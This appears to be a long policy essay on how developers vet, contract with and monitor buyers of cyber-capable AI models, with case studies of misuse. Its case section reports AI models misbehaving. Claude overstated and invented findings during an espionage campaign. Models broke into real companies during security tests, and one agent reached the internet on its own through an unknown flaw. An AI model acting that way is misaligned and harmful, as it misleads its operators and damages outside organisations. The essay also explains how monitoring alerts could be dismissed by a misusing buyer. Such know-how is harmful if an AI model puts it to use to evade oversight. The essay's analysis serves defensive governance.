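A company that fears how others will use a new model might pay to test its own systems with the model before everyone else gets it. *What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model than Selling Tokens?*, a speculative essay, imagines Anthropic charging Google, Microsoft and others for a 90-day security preview. The preview would give them time to repair their systems, and the essay calls their willingness to pay enormous.

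That is plausible for large companies, but the amount depends on how much the preview reduces their risk. Suppose a bank would lose $500 million in a serious attack after the model's release, and a preview would cut the chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%. The preview is worth up to $10 million to the bank. A clinic that would lose $1 million should pay no more than $20,000 for the same reduction, even if its patients would lose far more.

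Project Glasswing doesn't show what companies would pay for a preview, because Anthropic gave participants free credits and set the later price itself. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive compared Anthropic's approach to building a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman was criticising a competitor, and his figure matches the amount of credit Anthropic gave away. Given the risk reduction above, a bank would have to face a $5 billion loss for a preview to be worth $100 million.

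The essay says a paid preview would resemble extortion without meeting the legal definition. An extortionist makes the harm depend on whether the victim pays. In the imagined preview, Anthropic would release the model on the same day whatever Google decided. That makes it less threatening than the method of Jehiel and colleagues, in which the seller punishes a refusal by selling to the buyer that the refusing company fears most. The preview would become much more like extortion if the developer released the model earlier, or loosened its safeguards, when too few companies signed up.

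A developer that sells previews has an incentive to keep the public version's safeguards weak, because better safeguards make a preview less valuable. A preview that cuts the bank's risk from 3% to 1% is worth $10 million. If the public version blocked most attacks, the preview would cut the risk from 0.6% to 0.2% and be worth only $2 million, so the most the developer could charge each bank would fall by $8 million. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by charging only what the computing costs and by setting its safety standards for release before it sells any previews.

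Companies have sold early warnings about software flaws before. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) describes businesses such as iDefense, which paid people who reported flaws and passed the information to its clients. A client's subscription is worth more when everyone else is in greater danger, so the seller can gain if information leaks to attackers. Kannan and Telang found that a monopolist always has an incentive to misuse the information, almost always at a cost to society, and that a federally funded body would do better.

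The essay's conclusion is about incentives, but Anthropic has reported flaws to open-source maintainers without charging them. Anthropic also has competition, although the essay assumes that a worried company can't shop around because only the developer understands the danger. OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity model a week after Glasswing began, and a bank that can find the same flaws with a rival's model doesn't have to accept Anthropic's price. Competition protects the bank better than it protects the bank's customers, who would still depend on somebody choosing to pay.

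### Making the seller pay for misuse

C would be much safer if the seller had to compensate it. A seller that would owe C $20 million for selling to B would refuse B's $14 million, and C wouldn't need to know about the sale beforehand or find the money to take part. Legal liability would thus make the seller pay according to the harm, which a royalty on use can't do.

Suppose a security firm offers $250,000 for access and has a 1% chance of misusing the model and causing $100 million of damage, for an expected harm of $1 million. Ignoring computing costs, a developer that never pays for misuse would earn $250,000 by accepting, while one that pays for all the damage would lose $750,000 on average and so would refuse. If $20,000 of vetting could reduce the chance of misuse to 0.1%, expected damages would fall to $100,000, and the developer that pays for them could accept and earn $130,000 on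 average. Liability therefore gives a developer a reason to pay for vetting, and a stronger reason when the buyer could do more damage.

This works only if the developer can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem, in which the harm exceeds what the wrongdoer owns. Someone with $1 million has the same amount to lose whether he causes $1 million of damage or $100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make him as careful as he should be. He also has little reason to insure against losses he could never be made to pay.

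Most criminals who misuse a model would be unable to pay court-ordered damages. That is an argument for holding the developer liable, since it has more money and can decide who gets access. A contract that makes the buyer reimburse the developer is no protection if the buyer can't pay.

But a developer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose it has $10 billion and there is a 1% chance that its customers will cause $100 billion of damage. It could halve that chance by spending $200 million. This would prevent $500 million of damage on average, but the developer won't do it, because it can lose at most $10 billion and so would save only $50 million on average. The usual remedies are to require insurance or a minimum level of assets, or to set safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

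Liability can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose a small defender would pay $50,000 for access and use it to prevent $100,000 of losses to outsiders. There is also a 0.1% chance that someone will steal its access and cause $100 million of damage, an expected harm of $100,000. Society gains $50,000 on average if the defender gets access. But a fully liable developer would lose $50,000 on average and refuse, because it has to pay for the damage but gets nothing for the losses its customer prevents. A subsidy for defenders could correct this. A general exemption from liability could too, but it would also remove the developer's reason to keep attackers out.

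### The case for shielding developers

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers who meet safety standards should be protected from lawsuits when a customer misuses a model. He points out that fraud victims similarly can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and thinks it would make no sense to sue an electricity company because a customer misused its power.

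Under his plan, a government commission would license private organisations to set those standards. A developer could choose one of these organisations and submit to a yearly audit in return for protection from civil lawsuits over customers' misuse. It would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The plan wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, or from a model that escaped its control. The commission could withdraw a private organisation's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that organisation had certified.

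Ball prefers private organisations because he doubts that a government agency could keep up with the technology. He also fears that a single regulator would make it easier for professions and companies to lobby for rules that protect their jobs or profits.

The phone company is a better comparison for a model that anyone can buy than for one with restricted access. A phone company connects nearly everyone and doesn't ask what they plan to say. A developer selling Mythos reads applications, decides which organisations to approve, and can usually examine their traffic afterwards. The developer can therefore do much more to prevent misuse, and exempting it from lawsuits would remove more of its reason to be careful.

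How much of that reason remained would depend on the private organisations. They would compete for developers' business, so they might attract customers by being lenient. The threat of losing their licence is a deterrent, but revoking it would also punish every developer they had certified, and a commission might hesitate to do that to several large companies at once. Suggested improvements include making each organisation publish its tests and results, and making it put up money that it would lose if its standards proved careless, which could go towards compensating victims.

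Ball allows for the exemption to weaken or disappear above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Most victims of smaller attacks could then sue only the attacker, even though the developer could easily afford to compensate many of them. In the largest disasters, the developer would be liable but might be unable to pay. Such a rule would therefore influence developers mainly through cases where the damage exceeds $500 million but not the value of the company's assets.

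A lower threshold, combined with compulsory insurance, would give developers a reason to prevent more ordinary harm. Insurers would want to know how a developer chooses its buyers and could charge more if its checks were poor. But they would have few past cases from which to calculate a premium, and an insurer can run out of money in a large enough disaster.

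## What binds a buyer after access is granted?

An approved buyer must follow a contract, which the seller enforces through software settings, monitoring and the power to cut off access. OpenAI's Participant Addendum, for organisations doing security work, adds six clauses to the customer's ordinary agreement. OpenAI wrote it when its Daybreak programme was still called Trusted Access for Cyber. How well the clauses work depends on whether OpenAI would notice a breach and whether the customer would then have anything to lose.

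### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

The customer first guarantees that its application is true in all respects, and it must tell OpenAI in writing if the facts change. These terms cover both a firm that invented its references and an honest firm that gets a less honest owner a year later. OpenAI could spot a new owner in a public register, but it probably wouldn't notice that a firm had stopped running background checks. The guarantee won't deter an impostor, who has already lied on the form, but it makes him easier to remove because OpenAI can treat the lie as a serious breach without proving an attack.

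One clause allows the customer to use the model only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by its own staff. In another, OpenAI bans "cyber abuse", which includes unauthorised break-ins, credential theft, malware and help for sanctioned organisations, but makes exceptions for research, education and authorised testing that don't enable real harm. If someone at Calder Row, the invented testing firm in Leeds, wrote an exploit for a hospital's login page, a log may show the exploit but not whether the hospital agreed to the test. OpenAI might therefore learn of a breach only when the hospital complains. The risk of losing the account gives a careless tester a good reason to check the address before she starts, but it adds little to the risk of prison that a criminal already faces.

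The clause on credentials is meant to prevent diversion. OpenAI approves particular organisation accounts, API keys and users. Only employees who need access may have it, and the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. Without OpenAI's written consent, the customer can't share them with outsiders or sell access to the model's abilities. Breaches of this clause are easier to detect than most. If a key is normally used from Leeds in office hours and one night is used from three countries, somebody has probably stolen or shared it. A deliberate reseller could hide this by routing all the traffic through its own office.

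The customer must also report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. That works only if the customer notices it, and a firm that reports it risks losing its own access. The addendum does not promise leniency for prompt reports, and OpenAI would probably receive more of them if it did.

OpenAI can respond to a breach in any way it considers necessary, including by demanding more documents, adding conditions, going to court, or ending access without a refund. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's ordinary agreement gives customers more protection:

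| | Ordinary agreement | Addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Products for the customer's own customers | Allowed | Only with written consent |
| Suspension | OpenAI tries to give notice and to keep the suspension narrow | At OpenAI's sole discretion |
| Ending access for a serious breach | The customer has 30 days to fix it | At OpenAI's sole discretion |
| OpenAI's own losses | The customer usually owes no more than its last 12 months of fees | No limit |
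| Other people's claims against OpenAI | No limit | No limit |

The lack of a refund is less of a change than it sounds, because fees under the ordinary agreement are also generally non-refundable.

The last clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. If a hospital successfully sues OpenAI because someone used Calder Row's credentials in breach of the addendum, Calder Row has to reimburse OpenAI. The ordinary agreement already contains an unlimited indemnity like this, but the addendum adds unlimited liability for OpenAI's own losses. If Calder Row pays $100,000 a year and its breach costs OpenAI $400,000 to investigate, Calder Row would usually owe $100,000 under the ordinary agreement and $400,000 under the addendum.

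Calder Row might have to pay even if a thief used its keys, since it is responsible for all activity under them. That gives a firm with money a strong reason to guard its keys, but it has little effect on a fake company with no money to collect. The indemnity also protects OpenAI rather than the hospital, which gets nothing from this clause unless it has a successful claim against OpenAI.

OpenAI's current application form for Daybreak still requires accurate answers and a willingness to supply more information after approval. OpenAI's public rules for Daybreak keep the main limits on conduct, but they define cyber abuse as any compromise of an information system instead of listing techniques. The definition includes dual-use work that exceeds the tester's permission, which makes it clearer that permission to test one server doesn't extend to another. Ordinary Daybreak approval now doesn't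 allow companies to serve outside customers, and OpenAI directs those that want to do so to a separate partner programme. The public rules don't cover indemnities, so the addendum is still the better guide to what a breach could cost.

The addendum also contains terms for government work. Approved users must be supporting a government mission, government systems or infrastructure that a government has designated for protection. A defence contractor with this access can't use it to secure its own payroll system or develop a product. OpenAI exempts government bodies from the indemnity where the law forbids them to agree to one.

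Some of these limits are built into the software. OpenAI leaves Daybreak switched off until a customer's administrator turns it on for particular users or projects, and nobody can turn it on for the default project. An employee is therefore less likely to accidentally connect the company's public chatbot to a model with relaxed filters. An administrator could still break the rules by doing this deliberately in another project.

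### Anthropic's limits on users

Anthropic's cyber programme allows each buyer up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, and sets no default limit for Defense Access. In the upper tiers, a buyer can add only members of the team named in its application, and everyone it adds must meet the security requirements.

Limiting the number of users reduces the chance that credentials leak. If each user has a 0.5% chance of leaking their credentials in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 12% for a team of 25, 31% for a team of 75, and 92% for a company with 500 users. The limit doesn't help if someone on the approved team wants to misuse the model. It also doesn't restrict how many requests each person makes, so a single user could still do a great deal of damage with automated agents.

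Anthropic's developer console counts every administrator as a user, and a customer that exceeds the limit loses the relaxed filters in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. A company with 70 testers and five separate administrators has no room left. Appointing a sixth administrator would remove the relaxed filters for all 70 testers, perhaps in the middle of an urgent investigation. The penalty applies to careless customers without anyone having to prove a breach, but it seems harsh for a clerical mistake.

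Some conduct remains forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. A team with permission to test a power grid still can't ask Claude to help blow up a transformer, even as part of an exercise.

### Serving other people's customers

Calder Row needs separate approval before it can work for clients through what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the client never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can use the model only through a fixed function, provided the records are kept. For example, a hospital could upload a program and receive a list of repairs. Products that let customers prompt the model directly aren't yet eligible.

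The difference exists because Anthropic has vetted the company selling the product but knows little about its customers. If Calder Row put a chat box on its website, anyone who signed up could ask Mythos for an exploit without proving their identity to Anthropic. In a managed service, a Calder Row employee decides what to ask Mythos and can withhold a working exploit from a client who needs only the fix. A client can still lie about owning the server, but it has to deceive a tester who should be asking for proof.

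A chat box would also make it harder to cut off one bad user. If Calder Row served 1,000 customers through a single key and one was a criminal, Anthropic might see only that the traffic came from Calder Row. Revoking the key would also cut off the other 999. Anthropic could require every product to identify its users, but it would then rely on hundreds of companies to do its vetting.

The rule disadvantages small defenders. A clinic that could afford a cheap automated product may not be able to pay a tester by the day. Fixed-function products help, but the clinic can't ask them questions their designer didn't anticipate.

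OpenAI draws a similar line between its customers and its partners, and it helps partners build and test their products' safeguards before launch. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the companies that would use the models to protect their customers. Consent is easier to give to a few well-known companies than to every buyer, and having it gives those companies another advantage over a start-up that wants to sell the same service.

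### Limits in ordinary licences

Owners of other technologies also restrict how licensees use them. A field-of-use limit permits the use of an invention only for certain purposes. For example, a company might be allowed to use a patented coating on ships but not on aircraft. OpenAI's approved uses work the same way but are harder to police. An inspector can check an aircraft for the coating but can't tell from an exploit alone whether its target agreed to the test.

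Licensors often reserve a right to audit as well. A software company may count how many employees use its program, and a patent owner may check that a manufacturer has paid royalties on every unit. If the audit finds a shortfall, the licensee can usually fix it by paying the difference. But if a security firm's model access were used to hack a hospital, payment couldn't undo the harm, so an audit a year later would be a poor way to supervise the firm.

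OpenAI's addendum gives OpenAI no express right to visit a customer's offices or search the customer's computers, but OpenAI can demand documents as a condition of further access. Its ordinary agreement has an audit provision that lets the customer request an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's own security once a year. A seller that hosts its model has less need to audit buyers because it can examine their traffic as it arrives, though many buyers object to this monitoring.

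### Buyers who want no records

Under zero data retention, the seller keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. The customers who most want this often have the most sensitive work. A record of Calder Row's hospital tests would list ways into the hospital, and a thief who stole it from Anthropic wouldn't need a model to break in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how many companies in regulated industries have rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If these companies give another supplier custody of their data, they may also have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts.

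But without records, a seller can judge each request only on its own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in such an attack can look harmless. Records also protect honest buyers, because a seller who knows how a buyer normally behaves can more easily recognise when someone has stolen that buyer's key.

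Since June, Anthropic has kept Fable and Mythos traffic for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows longer retention for a safety investigation or a legal requirement. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. In August, it said it expected to serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A bank that disliked Anthropic's policy could therefore threaten to take its business to OpenAI.

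Anthropic has granted temporary exemptions that let eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use every model in the cyber programme this way. Anthropic may therefore have no lasting record of what some buyers do with relaxed filters, although its automatic filters still check each request. It can withdraw an exemption from a customer that misuses it, but it is less likely to notice misuse that builds up slowly.

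Zero retention for eligible customers on Amazon's cloud service ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS will then keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, without sharing it with the models' developers.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to give buyers confidentiality without giving up monitoring. It entered public beta for eligible customers on 23 November 2026, after private testing. Under Anthropic's cyber programme rules, eligible buyers will be able to store their own records once it becomes generally available.

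The system stores a customer's prompts and answers for 30 days in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. If the software finds any, it creates a Safety Case for the customer. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the Safety Case contains information such as the type of harm and the reference numbers of the suspicious conversations, but not the conversations themselves. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related data.

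The customer's control over its records is also limited. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that the customer's staff can't read the stored safety records directly either, because the system keeps them in a protected format. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests through the main interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents, so a law firm that uploaded its case files could be wrong to assume that Anthropic held nothing.

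The design should work well when the buyer is the victim. A hospital wants to know if someone has stolen its keys, and its staff can quickly tell whether a colleague was working at three in the morning. The design works much worse when the buyer is misusing the model, because Anthropic's software would send the alert to the buyer, who could investigate itself and report a false alarm. Anthropic would know about the alert but couldn't read the conversation to check the buyer's explanation.

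The alerts are also least useful for the buyers with the most freedom. An alert for exploit development probably means something has gone wrong at an accounting firm, but Calder Row could trigger the same alert by doing work that Anthropic approved. To tell the difference, someone has to know which system the exploit was for and whether its owner had agreed, and the alert includes neither. Anthropic could ask testing firms to register their targets in advance and have the software compare the list with the traffic. A criminal could register false targets, but investigators would then have specific claims to check.

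OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, has much the same strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details and can share them to appeal. OpenAI generally requires this system for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from itself even while the model processes them.

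In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on privacy technology at OpenAI, argues that encryption and related techniques can provide guarantees that outsiders can audit, so customers needn't rely on a company's policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because a customer that trusts today's scanning software has to decide whether to trust next month's version too.

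Neither system replaces letting a person at the developer read a suspicious conversation. Giving that up seems reasonable for a bank whose main danger is a stolen password. The case for keeping ordinary records is much stronger for a small firm allowed to write exploits, at least until the alerts can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

### Switching off access

The seller of a hosted model can enforce these terms even against buyers who intend to break the law and won't obey a contract. It can turn off their access without going to court or recovering a copy of the weights.

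For a buyer with an honest business, the threat of losing access can be a strong deterrent. A buyer that cares only about money will avoid misuse if

p × V > G

where p is the chance that the seller catches it, V is the value of its future access, and G is what it would gain from the misuse. If Calder Row expects to earn $200,000 a year from its work with Claude for five years, V is $1 million, ignoring interest. With a 30% chance of getting caught, it would risk $300,000 on average, which is enough to deter a theft worth $100,000 but not one worth $500,000. A fake testing firm has no honest income to lose, so V is only what it hopes to gain from later attacks.

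Switching off such a firm's access works mainly by interrupting the attack, so speed matters. An operation that needs the model every day for three weeks will probably fail if the seller notices in the first week, but an attacker who needs only one exploit can have it before the seller's first scan. The attacker may also return under another name or apply to another developer. OpenAI's ordinary agreement allows it to share information about abusive content after it suspends a customer, where reasonably necessary to protect others. That could include warning another developer, but the agreement doesn't require it.

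The power to switch off access also creates a risk for honest buyers, because an incident team could lose its tools during an incident. Anthropic's wording is somewhat narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, whereas OpenAI may act whenever it thinks its services or business require it. In a doubtful case, a good compromise would be to suspend one key, or restore the standard filters for a day, while the customer explains the activity.

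Sellers may also be too slow to act. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let them cut off a dangerous buyer but don't require them to. They would lose almost no revenue by suspending a four-person firm, but a lot by suspending a bank that spends $10 million a year. The people a breach would hurt aren't parties to either contract.

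## How has access reached people who were not meant to have it?

Almost all the misuse that Anthropic has documented involved models that anyone could buy. Those cases still matter for restricted access, because a vetting programme has to keep out the same people. Some open accounts under a false identity, and others are genuine customers who misuse their own accounts. Controls also fail through diversion, when an approved user passes access on, and through poor security, when someone steals access or a careless user lets a model reach the wrong target.

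### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

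The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Claude Code was on general sale, so they didn't have to prove it. An applicant for Red Team Access must now support that claim with a certificate or a client reference, but a state-backed group could probably afford to buy a firm that had both.

Monitoring detected the group because its activity went on for so long. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected, but by then some of the break-ins had succeeded.

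Claude Code is a paid product, so GTG-1002 was presumably a paying customer, although Anthropic did not explain how the group opened its accounts or who paid for them. At its busiest, the group sent several requests per second, so it would have looked like a very good customer in the sales figures.

Anthropic has since reported similar cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. As with GTG-1002, Anthropic's is the only public account of what happened on its platform, though the company says its attribution fits what others have published about the Russian group.

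### Accounts opened to copy the model

False identity is the main problem in distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The numbers soon grew. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, reports. In September, Anthropic accused seven companies and gave totals for five of them:

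| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

A seller that examined these accounts one at a time could easily miss the copying. The June figures for Alibaba average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could send in a morning. Alibaba's operation was more conspicuous on its heaviest day, when it sent nearly 3 million exchanges through just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each.

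Anthropic found the February campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of requests of the same kind. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly or to the press when TechInformed published its report. The September figures also come from Anthropic alone. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has used the accusations to argue for chip export controls and penalties. Its account is detailed and probably right about the general pattern, but outsiders can't check the totals or the attributions without the underlying records.

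The checks on new accounts failed first. According to Anthropic, people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its access routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification on all three. Sellers create such routes for people who might otherwise struggle to get access, but making access easier for students also makes it easier for people posing as students.

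Stricter identity checks should work fairly well against this kind of fraud, because anyone who wants 25,000 accounts would need as many convincing identities. They work less well once a network of accounts exists. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before it acts, and can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

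Some copying of a model's answers requires no account. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' conversations. A seller that checked every account holder perfectly could still have its model's answers copied in these ways.

Strong safeguards on one model can also lead people to turn to less protected ones. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but an approval programme at one company protects outsiders less if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker checks.

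Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Restricting access works well against distillation, because someone who needs thousands of accounts can't easily hide among a few hundred approved organisations.

### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

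The group needed help from an insider. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that one member worked for an outside company and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation. The group also used information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment and training start-up. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* reports that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. On 23 April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access.

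Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems. It did not publicly confirm who the users were or what they had done. The group's claim that it meant no harm is hard to verify, but it is consistent with Anthropic's later statement that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos.

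If Bloomberg's account is right, this was diversion, and more careful vetting of the Glasswing partners wouldn't have stopped it. Anthropic had chosen those partners because their software was important, but the group got in through a supplier that evaluated models. A seller therefore has to keep track of everyone with access, including contractors and testers, and hold them to the same rules as buyers. Anthropic's monitoring may also have missed the group, which had reportedly used the model for two weeks before the story came out. The company's statement referred to "a report claiming" access, which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from the press.

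### Customers behind the customer

Resellers divert access on a much larger scale, even though developers' terms forbid it. Anthropic found one account that looked like a single user but was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory.

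The filters let the work through because it was dual-use and explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. This supports Wybitul's argument for checking people, but a check on the account holder would have identified the reseller, not the scientist.

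Some end users reach a model without its developer agreeing to serve them and without knowing which model they are using. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person.

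Resold access can also support a fraud that looks harmless in each conversation. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. The profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic could not have seen from any single exchange that users were being deceived or charged. OpenAI's GPT-3-era product reviews might have raised questions about such a business, but only if the studio had applied under its own name and described its apps honestly.

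### A stolen key

Attackers with stolen keys can misuse a model through an honest customer's account. Anthropic linked cases of this to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attackers took one victim's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into.

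Checking the victim's intentions would not have helped, because the victim had done nothing wrong. Anthropic now requires approved security teams to change their keys weekly, which would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the attackers stole the new key too.

One attacker in the same investigation claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If so, he could have shown a vetting programme a real record of finding and reporting flaws.

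### Security tests that reached real companies

An expert organisation with good intentions can also cause a break-in. On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by the independent testing company Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access. The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a flaw in the other company's systems.

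Irregular was evaluating the model for Meta, not buying access, so the case doesn't show how Meta chooses customers. It is still useful evidence about competence, because approved security teams do similar work. They point a model at a system they have permission to attack, and a wrong setting could make it attack a system they don't have permission to attack.

Other developers had the same trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. In another post, Willison (2026) quotes a press report that Google had confirmed Gemini broke into three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran.

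Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent got onto the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw. A better configuration check could have prevented the Meta and Anthropic incidents but might have missed the flaw that OpenAI's agent used.

Red Team Access already requires outbound network controls, but a firm can attest to them truthfully and later get a setting wrong. A more reliable rule would require the firm to try to connect to a harmless outside address before every test and cancel the test if the connection succeeds.

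The delay in finding these incidents is worrying too. Anthropic found its first three only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A developer that can overlook break-ins during its own tests will probably also overlook some break-ins by its customers, whose work it sees less clearly.

### Which failures could vetting have stopped?

Several cases involve more than one failure, so the table gives the main one.

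| Case | Main failure | How it came to light | What better vetting could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Misuse by a customer | Anthropic's monitoring | Made the group support its claim to be a security firm |
| Distillation accounts | False identity | Patterns across many accounts | Blocked many of the accounts |
| Mythos Preview | Diversion | A source who spoke to Bloomberg | Little, unless it covered the supplier's staff |
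| Orthopoxvirus application | Diversion | Anthropic's investigation | Identified the reseller, but not its customers |
| Stolen AI key | Poor security | Anthropic's investigation | Required the victim to replace its keys often |
| Meta's test | Poor security, through carelessness | Meta's disclosure | Checked the set-up before the test |

Vetting is most useful against opportunists and people who need many identities. It can also improve security if the seller checks the buyer's settings. After an account passes vetting, only monitoring or a tip from someone else is likely to reveal what its user is doing.

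Of all the categories, misuse by genuine customers has the least evidence. The closest example is GTG-1002, but it lied about its work and had never gone through a serious application. Anthropic described no case in which an approved Mythos buyer attacked outsiders. The vetting may work, there may have been too few buyers for a rare event to show up, or an attack may have gone unnoticed.

### Why detected cases cannot give a misuse rate

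A misuse rate is the number of customers who misuse a model divided by the total number of customers. Developers have published partial counts of misusers and almost nothing about their total number of customers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught 80% of such accounts, there were 1,040 in all. If it caught 8%, there were 10,400. Either total is consistent with the count of 832, and calculating a misuse rate would also require the total number of accounts.

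The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people or companies were involved. Anthropic attributed the 24,000 accounts in the February accusations to campaigns by just three companies. The September cases are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because Anthropic selected them as the most notable and novel and said they weren't typical.

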